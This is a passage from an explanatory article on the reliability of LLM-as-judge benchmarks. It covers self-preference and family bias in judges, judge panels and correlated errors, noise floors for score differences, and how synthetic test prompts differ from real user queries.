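The judge term accounts for how strict the judge is, the selector term for how good that model's selections generally are, and the last term for differences between individual selections. With these accounted for, β_S measures self-preference. Kimi's large gap mostly disappears in this statistical model because nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly.

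With all ten judges, β_S was +0.181, a small but significant preference. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, it was +0.003. The researchers excluded these two because each gave at least 81% of its ratings to two neighbouring scores. Such a judge can distort the estimate even if it is unbiased. If its own selections are weak, the regression predicts a low score for them, so the judge's usual score looks like favouritism.

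The researchers dropped two judges after seeing their ratings, which on its own would be weak support for the conclusion. But they also ran an analysis that kept all ten judges and let the size of the bias vary by judge, and again found no significant average preference. The bias varied a lot between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the criterion.

### Why the results conflict

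Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, appear to contradict these findings, since 17 of their 20 models showed a significant bias. They had GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro score all the models' answers to 100 prompts from 0 to 10, and treated answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 as equal in quality. Each model then judged equal pairs that contained one of its own answers. A preference counted only if the model chose the same answer in both orders. The bias was

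β = (share of these pairs in which the judge chose its own answer) − (share of equal pairs between other models in which it chose a pre-selected answer).

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models and three had a bias close to zero.

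| Study | What the judge assessed | How the study controlled for quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Its own answer against another model's | Verdicts of three outside models | Large gaps for small models, small ones for most large models |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Its own and other models' inferior answers | Both had lost to the same better answer | About 90% of the apparent bias disappears |
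| Chae and colleagues | Selections from a fixed list | Regression on judge, selector and selection | No significant average preference |
| Yang and colleagues | Its own answer against one with a similar score | Scores from two outside models | Significant bias in 17 of 20 models, in both directions |

Part of the conflict comes from averaging. The biases of the 20 models in Yang and colleagues' study average less than 2 percentage points because positive and negative biases nearly cancel. Chae and colleagues' average is also close to zero, with large differences between judges. The two studies therefore agree more than their headline findings suggest. But a benchmark normally uses one judge, and an individual judge such as LongCat can have a large bias even when the average is near zero.

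The studies also differ in whether they count a judge's preference for its own style as self-preference. A judge that favours long answers with many headings, and also writes them, will prefer its own answers to equally good plain ones even if it can't tell who wrote either. The story selections rule out this effect. Yang and colleagues say that their baseline removes it, but judging by the formula, it probably doesn't. The baseline includes each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer as the pre-selected one in turn. If the judge is consistent on a pair, exactly one of the two counts towards the baseline. The baseline is therefore about half the judge's rate of consistent verdicts, whatever style it prefers. It corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers, but not for judges that favour their own style.

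A third difference is how well each study controls for quality. The two models that scored the answers for Yang and colleagues differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25-point difference allowed between "equal" answers. In many "equal" pairs, one answer may therefore have been better than the other. Three experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with the method on 79.8% of the pairs, which is respectable given that the researchers had picked difficult cases.

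The share of apparent bias that Roytburg and colleagues' baseline removed also varied by task, from 98.8% in mathematics to 79.2% on open-ended instructions and 67.6% on questions about truthfulness. In a medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) held each answer fixed and compared the judge's ranking of it with the rankings of outside judges. Self-preference persisted after the researchers accounted for position and for how generously each judge scored.

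Whether an undeserved point comes from style or authorship makes no difference to someone reading a leaderboard, but it does affect the remedy. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, which cut the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

Hiding the model's name helps only if the judge reacts to names. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports that revealing the names slightly reduced self-preference, by about 8%, although the researchers had expected an increase. Chae and colleagues, however, told judges that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", and the first label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the second, whether or not it was true. A prompt that asks a model to review work should therefore not describe the work as the model's own, but this change would do little for a benchmark that already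 hides the names.

### Favouring the family

Companies release models in families whose members usually share training data and methods, so a larger model from the same family as the one under test may not be an independent judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No judge compared answers it had written itself.

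It would be natural to check whether the Qwen judge supports Qwen's answers more than it supports the others. But Qwen wrote the best answers, so a fair judge would do that too. The researchers describe a judge's average support for a family as

*P*(judge *j*, candidate *c*) = μ + *a*ⱼ + *b*_c + γⱼ_c,

where *b*_c is the general strength of the candidate family and γⱼ_c is the extra support that this judge gives it. Comparing the candidates of one judge mixes *b* with γ. Comparing the judges of one candidate removes *b*, because all of them are judging the same answers.

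| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Qwen's and Yi's judges favoured their own model families by the same amount. The simpler method showed a bias of 16.0 points for Qwen's judge but almost none for Yi's, because Yi's weak answers hid its judge's favouritism.

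Each lift slightly overstates how much a judge favours its own family. Support in a comparison is zero-sum, so a judge that gives its own family 6 extra points takes about 2 from each of the other three. If all four judges do this, the measured gap is 8 points rather than 6.

The researchers also had people compare some of the answers without knowing their source. Adding these human verdicts to the regression did not reduce the family effect. But the two annotators agreed on only 66.5% of the pairs, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

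Familiar wording may explain part of the effect. The researchers measured how predictable the answers were to each judge, and found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) to answers from their own family as to other answers. Accounting for this reduced the family effect in the regression by 61%. This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because the same training could make a judge both find text more predictable and score it higher.

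These models date from 2024 and were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found a similar preference in newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 graded answers as acceptable or unacceptable. They were modestly less likely to call an answer from their own family unacceptable, in a regression that controlled for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed.

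### Favouring a student

A judge can also be related to a model from another company. Developers often train a model, called the student, on answers written by a stronger model. If that stronger model or a relative later acts as the judge, it may recognise features of its own writing in the student's answers. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied three connections between the judge and the model that wrote the training data: they were the same model, one descended from the other, or both belonged to the same family. Across several models and benchmarks, judges favoured the students related to them.

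The researchers describe this bias as harder to detect than earlier ones. For example, a small company might train an assistant on 50,000 answers written by a GPT model and publish it under its own name. A benchmark with a GPT judge would list the assistant as unrelated to the judge, and hiding the names would not remove the bias. The company may not have meant to influence the judge's scores. Without a record of where the training data came from, a tester could only look for signs of the connection, such as the assistant ranking much higher with a GPT judge than with others.

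### Does a panel of judges help?

Averaging the results of several judges reduces the effect of favouritism. If one of three judges adds 6 points to a related model's win rate and the other two are neutral, the average is 2 points too high. Among assistants that each have one relative on the panel, the effects roughly cancel out if those judges are equally biased, but an assistant without a relative is at a disadvantage.

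In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) popularised the idea of using a panel of models instead of a single judge. They replaced GPT-4 with three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The panel's scores had a correlation of 0.917 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4's, at less than a seventh of the cost. GPT-4 ranked another version of itself second, while Arena's voters ranked that version fourth.

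On one set of factual questions, the panel agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4 did (kappa of 0.763 versus 0.627). Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725, so the prompt accounted for much of the gap.

Several judges are worth more than one only if they make different mistakes. If each judge's errors have the same variance and every pair has error correlation *r*, the average of *n* judges is as precise as the average of

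*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Five judges with an error correlation of 0.5 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. Adding more judges of this kind can never raise the figure above 1/*r*, which is 2.

The table includes values of *r* measured for several panels in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) and Kohli's study of nine judges. The last row uses the middle of the reported range, 0.944 to 0.972.

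| Panel | Source | Error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three Gemini models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| One Qwen3 model asked five times | Yang, Hou and Yang | about 0.96 | 1.0 |

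Asking the same model again adds almost no information, and asking models from three leading companies adds less than it would if their errors were independent. The three companies' models in the table shared more errors than the three Gemini models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that accurate models tend to make the same errors, as do models from the same developer. Using a different kind of judge does not guarantee independence either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found correlated errors between language models and a second company's decision model on six of seven panels.

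Faulty labels may account for some of the correlation between strong judges. If 3% of a test's labels are wrong, accurate judges all disagree with those labels, and each judge errs independently on 5% of the correctly labelled items, the measured error correlation would be about 0.36, even though the judges share no real weakness. Hossain and colleagues showed that random changes to the labels hardly affected their result for the small open models, but those judges made many errors, so a few wrong labels would matter less. They do not claim to know why the leading models' errors coincide.

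A panel can have a higher effective number of judges and still be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the panel counted as 3.8 independent judges and its majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok counted as only 1.4 but was right on 93.3%. Adding weak judges raises the effective number because their errors differ from those of the other judges, but they also make more errors.

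Kohli's panel of nine judges did little or no better than its best member. On one set of questions, the majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best judge 71.8%. On two others, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and what independent judges would have achieved.

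This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because Kohli could identify the best judge only by checking the judges against human labels. A tester without such labels might pick the worst judge, and a panel protects against that. But counting the panel's votes as independent evidence makes a small lead look more certain than it is.

### When one family writes the whole test

In the closed case, models from one family write the prompts and the rubric as well as producing the answers and judging them. How much this distorts scores in practice is uncertain, but we can work out which errors the test can't reveal, because an error becomes visible only when some part of the test contradicts it.

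In the example of the tenant's deposit, the 30 days begin when she supplies her new address in writing. Suppose every model in a family has wrongly learned that the 30 days begin when she moves out. One model writes a question about deposits, and another writes a rubric that requires the move-out date. An assistant from the family passes by giving that date, while an assistant that explains the correct rule fails. Grading the answers twice, adding thousands of prompts or using another judge from the same family would all give the same result.

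Omissions are even harder to detect than false beliefs. If no model in the family has learned that the tenant must supply her address, the rubric won't require it, and no answer will lose marks for leaving it out. Similarly, a model that hasn't learned that some tenants pay their deposit to a third-party scheme won't write a question about it, so the test can't show that the assistants handle such cases badly. Shared preferences in style also go unnoticed, because the rubric may reward the family's usual tone and the judge may favour it too.

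A judge can still detect some errors from its own model family. A model that usually adds correctly may detect its occasional addition errors when it grades, and a large model may detect the mistakes of a smaller related model. A high score in a closed test is therefore evidence that an assistant consistently meets its family's standards, including any that are wrong.

Replacing only the judge leaves the model family's questions and rubrics in place. A judge from another company may favour the family's style less, but if it follows a rubric with the wrong date, it will still fail the assistant that gives the correct rule. A housing lawyer who checks the rubric can correct the date, and questions from actual tenants may cover problems that the family's models would not have generated. Even a few faulty rubrics can affect a ranking. If assistant A comes from the family that wrote the test and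 B does not, three rubrics that each lead the judge to pass A's error and fail B's correct answer would give A a lead of three answers out of 500, more than the two and a half that separate them in the published ranking.

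## How large must a score difference be before it means anything?

With 500 prompts, a gap of half a point between A and B is too small to show that either assistant is better. A different sample of prompts could easily move each score by 4 points, and grading the same answers again could put B ahead. More prompts would reduce the sampling error, but not the error from relying on one judge. A September 2026 study examined 17 published improvements on MT-Bench and found that all of them were smaller than the margin of error for a single judge.

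### Sampling error for A and B

The 500 prompts are a sample of all the prompts the benchmark's makers could have used. If a judge accepts a share *p* of the answers to *n* prompts, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For A, this is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 500), or 2.1 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.2 points, of the score that an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give. The 95% interval is therefore 61.8% to 70.2% for A and 61.3% to 69.7% for B. The half marks for answers the judge accepted only once would narrow these intervals slightly.

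Because A and B answered the same prompts, the gap between their scores is more precise than the two intervals suggest. An unusually hard set of prompts lowers both scores, so the effect largely cancels out in the gap. Only the prompts on which A and B get different verdicts affect the gap. If *d* is the share of such prompts among all *n* prompts, the 95% margin for the gap is about 1.96 × √(*d*/*n*).

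If each assistant had answered its own 500 prompts, the margin would be 5.9 points. With shared prompts, it is 3.9 points if the verdicts differ on 100 of them and 2.8 if they differ on 50. In the 100-prompt case, A's lead means that it won about 51 of those prompts and B about 49, which could easily happen in 100 coin tosses. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 31,000 prompts.

### Separating the sources of variation

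The choice of prompts is only one of several things that could have been different.

| Source | What could have been different | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Another sample would contain other easy and hard requests | More prompts |
| Answers | The assistant might write a different answer to the same prompt | More answers per prompt, or more prompts |
| Repeated judging | The same judge might give the same answer another verdict | More gradings of each answer |
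| Judge model | Another model might be stricter or prefer another style | More judges |
| Judge's instructions | Another wording might change what the judge accepts | More wordings |
| Scale | Marks from 1 to 7 might give another result than marks from 0 to 100 | Results on several scales |

Researchers measure these effects separately with a crossed design, in which every judge grades every system's answers to every prompt, ideally more than once. If all judges give low marks to every answer to one prompt, the prompt is hard. If one judge gives low marks to everything, that judge is strict. If one judge scores system A above system B across many prompts and the others don't, that judge's scores favor A.

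A study can't measure the effect of something it never varies. Zhu calculated a standard reliability coefficient from one judge's marks and got 0.522. The same calculation on the error-free marks gave 0.523, so the coefficient gave almost no information about the judge.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used a crossed design to work out how far apart two systems must be before a benchmark can tell them apart. For two systems graded on the same prompts by the same judges, the error variance of each system's average is

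σ²_δ = σ²_sp/*n*_p + σ²_sj/*n*_j + σ²_spj/(*n*_p*n*_j) + σ²_e/(*n*_p*n*_j*n*_r),

where *n*_p, *n*_j and *n*_r are the numbers of prompts, judges and repetitions. The first term reflects that some prompts suit one system better than another. The second reflects judges' preferences for particular systems, the third their preferences on particular prompts, and the last is repeat noise. The difficulty of the prompts and the strictness of the judges don't appear because they affect both systems equally. As with any single rater's leanings, more prompts do not shrink the second term. The smallest gap that the benchmark can detect with 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(2σ²_δ).

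If each system answers each prompt only once, the random variation in that answer is part of the first term. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimated this variation separately and found that it is smaller for stronger models, whose answers vary less. It also found that differences between judges made up over 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score in the default set-up. Some of that variance arises because some judges are stricter overall, which would cancel out if the same judge scored both systems.

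### How often repeated verdicts differ

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured repeat noise by having two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. The judges ran at the default temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. If a judge prefers one answer 40 times and the other 10 times, the flip rate is 20%. The average flip rate was 13.6%.

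Most questions had much lower rates, with a median of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight questions. Verdicts on knowledge and roleplay were steady, while those on coding, writing and reasoning varied most. The flip rate understates how often two single runs disagree. With a split of 40 to 10, two runs will disagree about 32% of the time.

But 13.6% is probably a high estimate for ordinary benchmarks. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, and the judges scored both above 9 out of 10 on average. The answer order also varied randomly between trials, so the flips include position effects. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate near 50%. At temperature 0, the flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

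A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases. Agreement reached 90% with three repetitions and 95% with 11. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 repetitions to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%. These are the repetitions needed to find the judge's usual verdict, which may still be wrong.

Random flips in a judge's verdicts partly cancel over a whole benchmark, but not enough to make a half-point gap meaningful. Suppose each verdict on an answer from assistant A or B has a 5% chance of differing from the judge's usual one. If the judge grades 500 answers from each assistant twice and the scores are averaged, these flips alone give the gap a margin of error of about 1.9 points either way. If A's usual lead were half a point, repeating both gradings on the same answers would put B ahead about three times in ten.

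Testers who repeat the grading need to check that the judge ran again. At first, the service that ran the judges in Anand's study returned stored copies of earlier replies for 99.8% of the repetitions, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand also found that fewer than one in four papers with a judged comparison stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once.

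### Noise floors and published improvements

Anand had nine judges score 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) from 0 to 5, three times each. The prompts came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a fourth set that Anand selected because systems scored very differently on it. The noise floor, which is the smallest gap between two systems that one judge can detect in one run, ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points with each benchmark's usual number of prompts.

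Anand then collected 60 improvements that papers had reported on comparable scales. The median was 0.28 points, below all four floors. Most of these papers used benchmarks whose floors nobody has measured, so the 17 improvements on MT-Bench are the fairest comparison. All 17 were below MT-Bench's floor of 0.54 points, and their median was 0.17. On MT-Bench's scale from 1 to 10, the floor is almost one point, so a score of 7.4 against a rival's 7.2 does not show that a method is better.

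Adding more questions would do little to lower MT-Bench's floor for a meaningful score difference. The floor is 0.63 with 30 questions and 0.54 with the usual 80. Anand's variance figures imply that it would still be about 0.47 with an unlimited number, because adding questions doesn't remove the judge's preferences for particular systems. Error bars that account only for the choice of prompts leave out those preferences, and Anand found such error bars too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

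The floor treats the judge as a random pick from the panel. A gap of 0.2 may therefore recur whenever the same judge repeats the test, and a paper that reports it may be right about that judge. The floor shows only that another judge might not find the same gap. The new method may still be better even if its result falls below the floor.

Anand's choice of judges probably makes the floors higher than a careful tester would find today. The panel included a judge chosen for being weak, an old one, and a second copy of another judge. With only the six current judges, real differences between systems could account for up to 80% of the variance in MT-Bench scores from a single judge, compared with 60% for the full panel. Using MT-Bench's own instructions and reference answers instead of Anand's general rubric also helped, but it lowered the floor at 30 questions only from 0.61 to 0.56.

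These refinements probably won't be enough to rank systems as close as A and B reliably. Neighbouring systems in the top ten differed by about 0.01 points on average. A single judge would put two such systems in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and using three judges hardly improved this.

Judges agreed much more when they compared each system's answers with those of a fixed rival. In this smaller test of 12 systems and 24 prompts, a single judge could rank the systems reliably. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Even with the order balanced, the smallest meaningful difference was 10.1 points with one judge and 500 prompts. Of 53 published improvements in win rate, 37 were below the minimum for their benchmark.

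Anand attributes this to the small number of prompts rather than to the judge, but by the study's own variance figures, even an unlimited number of prompts would lower the floor only to about 9.2 points. The judges could rank these systems reliably because the systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, even though one judge could not measure a win rate precisely.

### The judge's prompt, scale and model

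*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) varied the set-up of ten recent judges. In one task, the judges marked 600 answers to very hard questions as correct or incorrect, using the verified answers. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and asking them to reason less made no difference. Their true accuracy may be somewhat lower, because for 553 of the answers the researchers assumed that the verdict given by at least 90% of the judge set-ups was correct.

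The kind of error judges made varied much more than their accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Leniency fell from 81.3% with minimal prompts to 52.4% with the most detailed ones, a drop of 28.9 points. It varied more between judges, from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a difference of 56.1 points.

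These differences involve only a small number of errors. With minimal prompts, the judges made 406 errors in 12,000 verdicts and wrongly accepted about 330 answers. With detailed prompts, they made 475 errors and wrongly accepted about 249. The share of answers they accepted therefore fell by only about 2 percentage points. By the same calculation, Gemini accepted about 6 points more answers than GPT-5.6 Terra. Either difference would obscure the gap between A and B if each assistant's score came from a different set-up.

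In a second task, the judges rated how positive or toxic sentences were. Changing only the rating scale shifted a judge's average by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Most of this shift came from the −3 to 3 scale for toxicity, perhaps because judges took 0 to mean "neutral". Without that scale, the largest shift was 0.29 points.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that judges are broadly trustworthy in aggregate. Their results support this for averages over hundreds of items on tasks with clear standards, where the typical judge's average differed from the human average by 0.11 points. But an error that small can still change a ranking when the scores are close.

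Other studies found that the choice of judge matters more than variation between repeated runs or the prompt. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between ten runs of one judge. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that one judge's agreement with the reference verdicts varied by at most 0.6 points across temperatures, while small changes in wording could shift agreement by 1 to 5 points. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a multilingual study, the judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores and the prompting strategy for 1.2%. The combination of the two accounted for another 5.6%, so a prompt that makes one judge stricter may not do the same to another.

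Averaging can't remove the effect of a choice that stays the same throughout a test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends averaging over several judge models, temperatures and scoring methods, or reporting how the result changes with each.

### When the judge is replaced

Suppose A scored 66.0% in March, and a new version of A scores 69.0% in September, after the judge's developer has updated the judge. The extra 3 points may come from a better assistant or a more lenient judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues call this evaluator-replacement ambiguity. The new judge may also have different biases or be more accurate only on some types of prompt, or the program that extracts the verdicts may read the new judge's output differently.

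A newer or larger judge isn't always better. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions of models, nine in the Qwen3 family and nine in the MiniMax M2 family. Only two showed a clear gain in accuracy, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as the combination of model version, rubric, settings and software, so changing any part creates a new judge. This is a sensible rule for record-keeping, but some changes matter far more than others. Anand found that running the same model through a different provider caused at most 5% as much disagreement as using a different model.

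If the testers kept A's answers from March, they can have the new judge grade them. If the new judge accepts 68.5% of them, the apparent 3-point improvement shrinks to half a point. Without the old answers, the testers can't separate the change in the assistant from the change in the judge.

### Why repetition doesn't remove bias

Repeated grading reduces only errors that vary from one grading to the next. If a judge accepts one in a hundred of A's answers just because they have headings, grading every answer 50 times will give a more precise score that is still one percentage point too high.

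Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found judges that were both very consistent and clearly biased. They tested 21 judges at temperature 0, collecting repeated verdicts and showing the answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 means perfect consistency. Yet on MT-Bench, Qwen chose the answer in its favoured position 69.2% of the time and Gemini 62.5%, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had shown almost no position bias in Soumik's test, which used identical answers.

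Testers can cancel a position bias by swapping the order of the answers, but they have no similar way to correct a judge that is wrong about the law on deposits. In Yang and colleagues' study, the smallest Qwen3 model mostly repeated its own errors, and taking the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2% of pairs.

Agreement between different judges can be misleading for the same reason. On the SummEval summaries, Anand found that model judges' preferences for particular systems varied by 0.07 to 0.13 relative to the real differences between systems, compared with 0.34 for human experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. Anand describes the judges as more self-consistent than the experts, although some of that consistency may come from shared errors.

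Expanding the test from one judge and ten texts to nine judges and 50 texts raised the reliability of the scores from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised their rank correlation with the experts' consensus only from 0.60 to 0.71. Across all set-ups, the judges identified the experts' top three systems only 23% to 32% of the time, compared with 18.8% by chance, and adding judges or texts did not improve that rate.

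## How do synthetic prompts differ from real requests, and do models notice?

Even with a perfect judge and unlimited prompts, a benchmark would compare assistants A and B only on the kinds of prompt its makers chose. Prompts written by a language model are often longer, more complete and more evenly spread over topics than those people type, and these differences can change which assistant scores higher. Current models can often tell a test from real use when asked, but there is much less evidence that recognising a test changes the quality of their answers.

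### Where synthetic prompts come from

Testers usually generate prompts from documents, example prompts, or descriptions of people and situations, and each type of source affects the resulting prompts differently.

Testers can generate prompts from a document by giving it to a language model and asking for questions that it answers. This takes little effort and supplies a reference answer, but it makes every question answerable. The model has also read the document, which users usually haven't. Given a page about deposits, it might write: "What must a tenant supply in writing before the 30-day period for repaying a deposit begins?" The tenant in the earlier example could not have asked this, because she didn't know that she had to supply anything.

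Testers can also show the model some existing prompts and ask for more like them. A type of request missing from the examples will probably be missing from the test too. The style of the examples doesn't always carry over. In *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026), GPT-5.2 wrote queries for the Danish national encyclopedia after being given an article, a type of question to write and a set of real queries as a guide to style. Its queries still had a median length of 19 words, compared with 5.5 for real ones. The instructions also required each query to make sense on its own, which probably made them longer.

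A persona is a short description of an invented user, such as a nurse who has just moved out of a rented flat. A model that writes a prompt from a persona is likely to include all the relevant circumstances, whereas a real tenant might type "landlord wont return deposit" and leave the assistant to ask for the rest. Scenario templates have slots for details such as an occupation and a problem, which a program fills in. Combining 25 occupations with 20 problems gives 500 prompts, and each problem appears in 25 of them, however common it is among real users.

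Testers can counteract these traits, for example by asking for short or unanswerable requests. But to do this well, they need to know what real requests look like.

### An advantage that shrank on real queries

The Danish encyclopedia's question-answering system searches its articles and has a language model write an answer from the results. Hussain and Nielbo tested several search methods on real and synthetic queries. One method, Hybrid, combines keyword search with search by meaning. Another, HyDE, has a language model write a hypothetical answer and then looks for passages that resemble it. The whole process took 2.6 times as long with HyDE as with Hybrid.

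The researchers measured coverage, the share of queries for which a method found any source. HyDE's coverage was 32.9 percentage points higher than Hybrid's on synthetic keyword queries, but only 14.2 points higher on real queries (86.4% compared with 72.2%).

Hussain and Nielbo attribute this difference to the length and richer vocabulary of synthetic queries. Length can't explain it here, because the synthetic keyword queries were slightly shorter than the real ones, averaging 6.5 words against 7.0. Vocabulary is a more plausible explanation. Users often typed just the name of a topic, such as "human anatomy", which keyword search can match to an article, while the synthetic queries strung together related terms, as in "impressionism French painting 19th-century style".

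The paper emphasizes a larger contrast, reporting that over 90% of synthetic queries suggest a need for a language model's help, while only 27.8% of real queries need it. These figures are not comparable, because the 27.8% is the share of real queries for which Hybrid found nothing, and the same share of synthetic queries was about 21% to 38%, depending on their wording. On the synthetic set where Hybrid did best, HyDE led by only about 14 to 16 points, similar to its lead with real users. All the synthetic sets came from the same 1,000 generated questions, so rewording alone could double HyDE's apparent advantage.

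Which design scored higher also depended on the queries. Hussain and Nielbo built a system that tries Hybrid first and uses a language model in the search only if Hybrid finds nothing. On real queries, a model judge scored this system 0.140 points higher on a five-point scale than one that always used HyDE, but on the synthetic keyword queries the judge scored it 0.139 points lower.

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) made a similar comparison for a student chatbot at the Warsaw University of Technology. They used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate 1,851 questions from a faculty's web pages and documents. They also asked students what they had recently needed to know, and got 322 questions from 89 people.

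| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Share about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Share answered by the three most needed pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Share with no single page that answers them | 0% | 49% |
| Right page among the first five search results | 82.0–89.6% | 52.7–54.5% |

The rows on the most needed pages and on search results cover only the 165 student questions that a single page could answer. The other 157 needed live data or personal details, or were too vague. The chatbot should often have said so or asked a clarifying question, and the generated questions never tested whether it would.

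The search method that did best on the generated questions had no advantage on the students' questions, and took eight times as long as the fastest method. The best method on the students' questions beat it by only three questions out of 165 (54.5% to 52.7%), so Kucia and Gawlik's claim that the ranking inverts is too strong. More worryingly, a program that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages would also have scored 54.5%.

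Topic alone doesn't explain the drop in search results, because the drop appeared in six of the seven largest categories the two sets shared. But the students' questions were not live traffic either, and Kucia and Gawlik point out that people may write less in a survey than to a chatbot.

### Do generated tests rank systems correctly?

A generated question can meet every requirement and still be too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo create new versions of two human-written reading tests. DROP's questions are about quantities in a passage, and CondaQA's are about what follows from a negated statement. Sixteen language-technology researchers compared human and generated items, and judged the generated questions valid slightly more often than the human ones (64.5% vs. 58.1% for CondaQA and 81.2% vs. 78.1% for DROP).

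Five models then answered the questions in both versions. The table shows accuracy on CondaQA and, for DROP, a score for how closely the words in an answer match those in the correct answer.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
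| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated versions, although Llama's CondaQA score hardly changed. GPT-4o rose from last place to first on CondaQA, but on DROP the models finished in the same order on both versions. Gill and colleagues also used a stricter measure for CondaQA, which counts a question only if a model answers it correctly for all four versions of a passage. On this measure, Llama fell from first place, with 51.2%, to last on the generated version, with 36.4%. The samples were small, so some of these changes in order may be due to chance.

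The researchers kept only generated questions on which at least two of three people agreed about the answer. This removed ambiguous questions, but may also have removed some hard ones. The researchers suggest that breaking the generation into small, checked steps may also have made the questions easier, as well as more valid.

An easier test can still be useful if it puts systems in the right order. Using four datasets, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared rankings based on human questions with rankings based on questions generated by GPT-4o. Two of the datasets contained real questions to assistants at the software company Pega. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

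τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

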